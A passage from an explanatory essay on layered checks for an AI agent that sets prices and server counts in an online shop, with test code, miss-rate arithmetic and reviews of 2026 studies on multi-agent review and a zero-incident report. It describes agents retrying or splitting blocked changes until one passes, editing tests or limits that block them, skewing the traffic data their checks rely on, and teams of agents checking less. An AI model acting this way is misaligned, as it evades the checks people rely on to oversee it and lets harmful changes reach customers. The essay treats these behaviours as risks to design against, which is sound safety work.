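for price in [0.29, 0.00, None, 3000.00]:
    if submit({"test-kettle": price}) != "hold":
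        stop_pipeline()

if submit({"test-kettle": 29.10}) != "promote":
    alert()
```

The last test matters because a check that refuses everything would pass the others. The script then puts the price back to $30.

These bad prices test only the cap, which stops them before the gate runs. To test the gate, the script must make a change that passes the cap, such as a small cut to the price of single items that makes a hidden multipack cost more than its contents bought separately. To test the assertion, it can make the hidden item's page show an old price after a commit and check whether the alarm goes off.

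A few successful tests show that a check is running, but give little information about how often it misses bad changes. A check that misses 10% of them still has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row.

To look for shared weaknesses, the shop can run all three checks separately on the same 200 bad changes. If the checks fail independently, about 7 changes should get past all three at the miss rates above. If 17 do, the checks probably share a weakness. Ghanem proposes a related test that divides a reviewer's miss rate on the author's own mistakes by its miss rate on independently planted mistakes. A ratio above 1 means the author and reviewer tend to fail together.

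The test also has to break the data that the checks use. If the traffic counter works normally during the test, 200 bad changes won't show what happens when it sticks at zero. The script should hold the counter at zero in a test copy and record which checks still pass.

### When the agent responds to a refusal

In the arithmetic so far, each bad change is a single attempt, but a blocked agent may split it into permitted steps or vary it until a version passes.

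At the rates above, ignoring the shared fault, the cap and the gate together miss 12% of bad changes. If an agent tries five different bad versions, each with an independent 12% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one goes live is 1 − 0.88^5, or 47%. This estimate is too high if the agent corrects its mistake after the first refusal, which is more likely when the notice explains what failed. An agent can get a bad change through this way without intending to deceive, just by continuing to try to finish its task.

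OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. An agent that persistent may keep retrying after a check refuses a change, so the harness should count refusals across the whole task and, after two or three, keep the old values until a person reviews the change.

An agent may also change the check. Editing a test that blocks its work can look like an ordinary repair, and so can raising a limit in a configuration file. OpenAI reported that agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) also covers the incident.

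The agent must not be able to write to the check, its limits or its data. Permissions can mostly protect the check and its limits, and they should cover the timer that starts the assertion as well as the gate's tests and the file of limits.

Protecting the data is harder, because the agent's ordinary work affects it. The price it sets tonight becomes tomorrow's baseline, so the shop also needs list prices set by a person. The agent can also influence a measurement without writing to it. If it removes too many servers, the site turns customers away and records less traffic, which seems to justify another cut. Counting attempted requests at a point outside the shop's servers would avoid this.

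### A second agent as reviewer

A second agent can review the first one's changes, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in a team often check less than an agent working alone.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

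Across five Claude models, the single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs. The gap was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice missed patients or fix the problem once they noticed it.

Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. In their statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, these differences accounted for only 16%, so something else must also have contributed.

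Some teams required a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager to approve each piece of work before a coder could finish it. This didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. In the most effective arrangement, one coder was the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements. These teams came close to the single agent's results in most cases.

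The study covers only Claude models, and the teams built new software instead of reviewing changes to a live system. Still, it suggests the shop should make a reviewing agent responsible for the whole branch and require it to run the result. The rule above would let that agent edit the branch but not the gate.

Which model does the checking also matters. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even without being told who had written them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than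 two reviews by the strongest outside model, so that model may just have been a better reviewer.

### A report of zero critical incidents

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a complete layered system in which agents repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. It includes checks similar to all three discussed here. It limits how many devices an action may affect, tests each plan against fixed rules before carrying it out, and rolls back a repair if health tests fail afterwards. Malik, who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, reports that there were no critical incidents, and that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without a person and made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases.

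The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or actions behind these figures. If no critical incident occurs in n independent actions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 actions and 0.03% after 10,000, so without the number of actions, we can't tell whether zero incidents is strong or weak evidence that the rate is low.

Malik's explanation of the zero is also narrow. Malik credits the safety framework with keeping potentially harmful actions from reaching production "without appropriate verification". Taken literally, a harmful action that passed verification wouldn't count. Malik's further claim that no unnecessary repair visibly affected customers is stronger, but it doesn't cover necessary repairs that went wrong.

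The comparisons are hard to assess too. Malik reports that the agents cut repair times from hours to minutes, but doesn't show that the faults people had repaired were equally simple. A chart compares the layered system with a single layer of authorization without giving the underlying data. The paper also omits how many bad actions each layer stopped, how many only one layer caught and how many safe repairs the layers blocked. Without those counts, an outsider can't tell whether the layers prevented harm or the agents rarely proposed anything harmful.

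One of the safeguards requires several "independent model invocations" to agree before a critical decision. Yang's two judges both missed nearly five times as many dangerous actions as they would have if their errors were independent, so requiring agreement may provide much less protection than it seems to.
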